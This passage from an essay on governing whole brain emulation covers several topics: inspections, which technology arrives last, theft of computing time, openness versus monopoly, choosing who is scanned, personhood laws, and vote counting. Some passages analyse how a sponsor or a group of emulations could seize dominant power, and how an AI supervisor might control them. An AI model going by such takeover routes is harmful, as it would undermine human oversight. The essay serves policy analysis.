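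This works better against a rogue emulation than against a private server. Free emulations can refuse to trade with a rogue, and can help the police catch it, but they can't help prisoners they don't know about. They would at least want to look for them. Hanson expects mind theft to cause great moral outrage, and every clan would have to worry that some of its own members were prisoners.

An owner might also stop emulations from wanting to resist. Hanson assumes that emulation makers could make small changes to minds, but Alexander thinks the changes would go much further. Employers could give workers the equivalent of strong stimulants without the bodily side effects. An employer who controlled the reward centres in workers' brains could make them want only to finish their current task. Alexander considers this worse than slavery, and fears that competition would spread it until the economy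 ran almost entirely without human purposes. The commenter who worried about ruthless uploads similarly asked whether a company that used only human minds could beat one willing to build strange new ones. Wyeth thought regulators might put the second company out of business.

They could do so only if they knew what the company was running. Finding altered or imprisoned emulations would require inspections in every country, and perhaps on every large computer, much the same as those needed to find John Smith's secret workforce. Clans, firms and cities could share control of the inspectors, so that no single owner or government could tell them where not to look. If one government controlled all the inspectors, it could protect emulations from their owners, but the emulations would have no protection from that government.

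## What could be settled before the first emulation runs?

Governments would find it much easier to agree on inspections before any of them has emulations to hide, because nobody knows yet who would lose from being inspected. The same is true of decisions about how quickly to develop the technology, whether to publish it, whom to scan, and which rights an emulation should have.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg looked for choices that would make emulation safer. They concluded that the danger probably depends on which parts of the research come first, and that it also seems to depend heavily on whether people can stop others from stealing time on their computers.

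### Why sooner might be safer

Running an emulation requires a scan, enough neuroscience to turn it into a working model, and a powerful enough computer. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came soon, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If the first emulation fills a data centre and runs slower than a person, its sponsor has only one slow worker, and everyone else has time to pass laws and start their own projects.

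Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made rough numerical estimates of the order of events. His program generated 100,000 possible histories, each with randomly drawn values for the detail an emulation needs, the project's budget (from $1 million to $1 billion), the speed at which computers improve, and the dates when scanning and neuroscience are ready. In each history, emulation becomes possible when the last requirement is met, and Sandberg then calculated how many emulations could be run for $1 million.

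If hardware is the last technology to arrive, $1 million would run between a thousandth of an emulation and one. If scanning or neuroscience arrives last, $1 million might run hundreds, because computers will have kept improving. In the top quarter of those scenarios it would run billions, though Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take such extreme results. A sponsor with $1 billion could therefore start with anything from a single emulation to an enormous population.

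In Sandberg's model, hardware arrived last in 56 percent of the histories that produced an emulation, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. With different data on past computer prices, hardware's share fell to 32 percent and neuroscience's rose to 51 percent. Sandberg warns that the model mostly reflects his own guesses. The more recent *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* names experimental data as the bottleneck, which suggests that hardware won't come last. If so, the world is already building up the spare computing power that worried Eckersley and Sandberg, mostly in data centres meant for AI.

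Baum's article in Scientific American makes a case for pausing neuroscience and brain imaging until people understand whether uploading is a good idea. He isn't sure about a pause, because the same research improves medicine, and he thinks its benefits probably outweigh the risks for now. Another drawback is that computers could keep improving during a pause. If the price of computing halved every two years, a ten-year pause would let the first sponsor run 32 times as many emulations for the same money.

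### Scanning brains before anyone understands them

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If laboratories learned to scan whole brains in 2050, but nobody could turn a scan into a working mind until 2060, thousands of scans might be in storage by then. The discovery that made one of them run could make the rest run too. If scanning came last, the first complete scan would run almost immediately, and Sandberg notes that a few brains might become the templates for many emulations.

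If the first emulations were made from more people, it would be harder for one person's values to dominate. But one company might still operate them all, and if it stored all the scans, it could choose which ones to run.

This order of events also gives the least warning. If neuroscience arrives last, the breakthrough may come after years of little apparent progress, and Sandberg expects plenty of spare hardware to be available by then. If hardware arrives last, people can watch working animal emulations for years before anyone can afford a human one. The two suggestions therefore conflict, because the sequence that puts the most people into the first group may also let the operator run them in huge numbers from the first day.

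Alex Mennen, who has written about a future where uploads come before human-level AI, had another reason to prefer work on scanning. Better models of neurons might help developers build brain-like AI, which he thought more dangerous than an emulation because it wouldn't start with human values. A commenter replied that scans might help AI developers just as much, because they could train AI to imitate recorded brain activity years before anyone could emulate a whole person.

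### Who controls the computing time?

A sponsor that has to buy or rent every computer is limited by its money and its suppliers, and a government that sees the sponsor's orders can tax the project or refuse it electricity. If the sponsor can run emulations on other people's computers without permission, those limits disappear. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, and more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

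For example, a sponsor might own enough hardware for 1,000 emulations in a world whose computers could run ten million. If it could steal 1 percent of the world's computing time, it could run 101,000. A rival with better attackers could steal the sponsor's computing time, and might take the emulations as well. Neither side could then judge the other's strength by counting its data centres, so each would have more reason to fear a sudden attack.

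Defences against theft don't have to be perfect, as long as stealing an emulation costs more than renting one, or owners usually notice a theft before the thief has gained much. In 2014, Eckersley and Sandberg pointed to some arguments that computers running emulations could be secure, but AI can now help both attackers and defenders. Their conclusion about ownership doesn't depend on which side they expected to win.

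### Open development or a monopoly

Eckersley and Sandberg think open development would make emulation safer if those computers can be made secure, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software. Publication shortens the leader's head start and so limits the growth it allows. It also lets outsiders check whether a supposed emulation is faithful. Publishing the software wouldn't require publishing any particular person's scan.

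Mennen worried that an operator could use mass trials like those Shulman describes to make an emulation cleverer in each round, without understanding brains well enough to be sure that its values would survive. The operator could reduce the danger by leaving long gaps between rounds, so that the improved minds had time to work out how to preserve their values, or by stopping after a modest improvement. But these precautions work only if everyone who can alter emulations takes them. Mennen concluded that strict regulation or a monopoly seemed safer than making the technology widely available.

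The arithmetic supports his view if carelessness is the main danger. If each group with the software has an independent 2 percent chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 2 percent with one group, 18 percent with ten and 64 percent with fifty.

The comparison looks very different if the main danger is someone who wants to rule. If each group also has a 20 percent chance of being controlled by such a person, a monopoly has a 20 percent chance of putting the world's only emulations in a would-be ruler's hands. Fifty groups would probably include about ten would-be rulers, but each would have 49 competitors with the same technology. Openness is supposed to prevent the lead that a monopoly creates, but it makes Mennen's accident more likely. Mennen expected people who worried more about bad actors than about accidents to disagree with him.

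Neither openness nor a monopoly on emulation software works well if computers are insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg accept that openness may then be more dangerous, since anyone who steals computing time would already have the software to use it. But a monopoly wouldn't last, because thieves could secretly take the software, leaving law-abiding competitors with nothing to match them. Better security is therefore worth having before anyone settles the argument about openness.

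A compromise would be to let anyone run unaltered emulations but require a licence to alter them. But the crude method of alteration Mennen describes needs little more than the ability to run copies and test them. Enforcement would depend on inspecting computers, and Shulman doubts that one country could keep such limits for long. If emulations let economies double within weeks, a country without the limits could quickly become dominant, and others might drop theirs to keep up. The limits would have to be international before the fast growth began.

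Some people object to the research itself, open or not. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers can't reach a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, and that these would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds that the research may not matter much, because most of its benefit depends on a worldwide moratorium on AI that gives emulation time to mature. Whoever enforced such a moratorium would presumably already be inspecting large computers, and could look for emulations at the same time.

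### Whom to scan, and how many

Mennen points out that the first destructive scans may be very risky, since the scan kills the volunteer and may not produce a working emulation. People who accept those odds will tend to be unusually comfortable with risk. If the sponsor also plans to alter the emulation, it will need someone who isn't horrified by the thought of many mentally damaged copies of themselves, which will also put off cautious people.

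The effect could be large. If one person in a hundred is reckless, and reckless people are fifty times as likely to volunteer, about a third of the volunteers will be reckless. Mennen saw a weaker effect in the other direction, because people who are keen on uploading today often worry about AI safety too. A commenter suggested using the preserved brains of safety-minded people who had asked in advance to go first. This would avoid recruiting only people willing to die for the project, though those who went first would still have to accept a greater risk that their revival fails. The commenter also feared that groups racing each other would abandon such care.

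Shulman thought humanity might do best to shape the character of the first emulations through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation". If the first emulations were benevolent, the larger groups that grew out of them might keep more human values. This is sensible advice for a public-spirited project, but a sponsor that wanted power would use the same tests to find someone who put the sponsor first.

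A selection panel also can't test candidates under the conditions that matter most. It can review how someone has treated colleagues and used modest authority, but not how they would behave with a million copies of themselves and nobody able to stop them. Wei Dai, commenting on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, found uploading carefully selected people somewhat acceptable but "a lot scarier" than Dai's own plan, partly because power corrupts.

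Wyeth's answer is that more than ten early emulations could restrain each other, so no one would have to pick a perfect person. He would wait until the technology had been well tested. If each person scanned had a 20 percent chance of turning into a power seeker, scanning one person would mean a 20 percent chance that the only emulation was a power seeker. With eleven people, there would be a 91 percent chance that the group included at least one, but only about a 1 percent chance that power seekers were a majority.

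That calculation optimistically assumes that the eleven people turn bad independently and have equal resources. They may not turn bad independently if one panel chose them all for the same qualities. And if one of them can run a thousand copies while the others can run one each, an honest majority of the eleven would have very little power. A project that wanted emulations to restrain each other would have to divide the hardware as well as choose the people, and preferably give the emulations different operators.

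Dai also doubted that a small selected group could represent everyone else. Wyeth had suggested selecting the first batches of emulations for philosophical competence, so that they wouldn't lock in a mistaken idea of what to want. Dai replied that philosophical competence correlates with atheism, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented and many people would oppose the project. A lottery would be fairer, but only people willing to be scanned would enter it.

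Dai's plan was to pause AI for decades, probably enhance human intelligence, and only then build an AI assistant good enough at philosophy to help solve the remaining problems. Wyeth liked the idea of a pause but didn't think governments could keep up a very long one, because cheaper computing would make it increasingly hard to enforce. He hoped that rules for a society of emulations could prevent the worst abuses, but admitted that the record so far isn't great, since people have factory farms despite laws against animal cruelty.

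### Would the law treat an emulation as a person?

No legislature seems to have passed a law written for emulations, but some US states have AI laws that could cover them. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in a similar list of things. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes these laws as reactions to campaigns for the rights of animals, nature and AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) also lists North Dakota and Tennessee as states with such laws, but Liebman points out that the final version of North Dakota's law only defines "person" and doesn't forbid granting personhood.

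A lawyer might argue in Idaho that an emulation isn't *artificial* intelligence, because the intelligence came from a human being. That argument would be much harder to make in Tennessee, where the state's code has excluded any software program, computer hardware or machine from the definition of "person" since April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. An emulation is a software program even if its intelligence is human. The same definition counts corporations as persons, as LegiPlex notes, so an emulation couldn't ask a Tennessee court for protection from a company that claimed rights over it, although the company could ask the court to protect those rights.

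The law would cause a founder who scanned himself to lose power, because his emulation probably couldn't inherit or vote his shares. But a sponsor who hired a volunteer would gain power, because the volunteer's emulation would have no rights to assert against the sponsor. AI Frontiers observes that the state laws don't settle whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation, so the founder might get around the problem by leaving his shares to a company whose directors had promised to follow the emulation's advice. He would have to hope that they kept the promise.

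*Legal Personhood of Potential People* argues that legislators have borrowed their idea of a person from embryo laws, which rely on human genetics. An emulation would fail a test based on genetics even if it remembered a whole human life. Corporations fail it too, yet the law has long treated them as persons, and the article criticises the test for not explaining this.

Legislators could give emulations some legal rights without making them full citizens. On the bundle theory that Liebman describes, personhood is a collection of separate rights and duties. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* points out that a corporation, for example, can own property and sign contracts but can't vote. A state could similarly protect emulations from torture and unauthorised copying, and let them sue, before deciding whether they could vote.

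In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy, which means treating emulated animals much like the animals they copy. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* predicts that scientists will emulate animals before humans, so laboratories could practise the principle early. If it were applied to people, some of an operator's ordinary powers could become crimes, even without proof that emulations are conscious. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, Sandberg raises the harder cases of an emulation that has rights but leads a life not worth living, or can't express its wishes, and asks when anyone should switch it off.

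Legal rights wouldn't help an emulation that could speak only to its operator. It would need regular contact with a lawyer or inspector whom the operator didn't choose, and some way to prove that nobody had reset it before the visit.

A person who owned their own brain scan would have some control before any emulation ran. The closest existing rules cover neural data, such as readings from a headset that records brain activity. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) finds that this year's state bills generally require a company to get consent before it processes such data. Their definitions of the data vary, and some might not cover a map of a dead brain. Consent is also weak protection if the person can sign everything away before the scan. A stronger rule would let the emulation withdraw permission for further copies, but that works only if the law recognises the emulation as someone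 who can refuse.

Existing laws may be hard to revise in time. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) looked at bills and laws in nine states and found that none expires or requires a scientific review. It suggests a ten-year limit, or a review that starts automatically when a body such as the US National Academies reports a major change in the science. Legislators could treat the first faithful emulation of a mouse as such a change. A legal challenge to Utah's law was pending in June 2026.

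### Why one vote per copy fails

Copying would make an ordinary right to vote easy to abuse. AI Frontiers warns that a single company could create huge numbers of digital voters. Suppose a country has ten million human voters, one side leads by 200,000 votes, and an emulation costs $1 an hour to run at human speed. If every copy can vote, a clan that backs the losing side could change the result with just over 200,000 copies, which would cost about $200,000 if each ran for an hour. With just over ten million copies, it could outvote every human in the country.

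An operator can wait out a waiting period cheaply by slowing the copies down, because running one at a thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much as running it at human speed.

| Requirement for a vote | Cost per copy | Cost of 200,000 votes | Cost of 10 million votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run for one hour | $1 | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Run for a year at human speed | $8,760 | $1.75 billion | $88 billion |
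| Run for a year at any speed | $8.76 | $1.75 million | $88 million |

Early emulations would cost far more than this, so the first sponsor couldn't win an election this way. The rule would become dangerous as hardware got cheaper, and by then millions of emulations might already have votes and object to losing them.

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI and ethics, proposes counting the original human instead. An upload would inherit the vote and rights of the person scanned, and further copies would divide them. The original, if still alive, would also share the vote. This would give emulations rights without rewarding anyone for making copies. Dearnaley thinks emulations need rights because they would have human desires and resent being second-class citizens, and because few people would agree to a scan that made them slaves.

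If all the copies of one person share a single vote equally, a copy that disagrees with its only sibling can make 99 more of itself and control 99 percent of the vote. A better rule would divide only the share of the copy that duplicates itself. The sibling would keep half a vote, and the other copy would split its half with any new copies it made.

Counting originals could also give emulations too few votes. In Hanson's forecast, most emulations are copies of fewer than a thousand people. A trillion emulations might then have a thousand votes between them, against about eight billion humans. The emulations would do nearly all the work, and probably most of the policing, with almost no say in the law. Humans might like that arrangement, but they would depend on the emulations to keep accepting it.

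An operator could also control a vote without making any copies. It could show an emulation false news, ask how it intends to vote, and reset it and try again until it gives the answer the operator wants. Unless emulations first have some protection from their operators, whoever runs the computers would mostly control their votes.

### Equal votes and unequal minds

Dearnaley doesn't think fair voting would be enough. In his view, human societies work reasonably well because people have roughly similar abilities and the law restrains those who misbehave. He doubts they would keep working if some emulations became much cleverer than others. The danger would extend to most emulations as well as to humans. Someone who uploaded early and raised their IQ to 1,000 would still be in serious trouble if a person with Stalin's morals reached 10,000.

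Dearnaley sees two kinds of remedy. One is to forbid most of the things that give emulations an advantage, such as running fast, copying themselves or upgrading their minds, and perhaps allow only harmless ones such as backups. The other is to let emulations gain greater abilities only on certain conditions, such as giving up their mental privacy, letting someone alter their values to make them less selfish, or accepting close supervision by an AI. He wants that AI to be at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload and to have no selfish aims. He thinks people must learn how to build such an AI before uploading can be safe.

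People could try prohibition before they know how to build a trustworthy AI, but it is the remedy most likely to fail if one country refuses to take part, for the reasons Shulman gave. Dearnaley's conditions raise a different problem, because a government that could read emulations' thoughts and change their values would have more power over them than any sponsor. His plan is safe only if the supervising AI is unselfish and nobody can secretly change whom it serves. Otherwise, whoever controlled that AI would also control the emulations.
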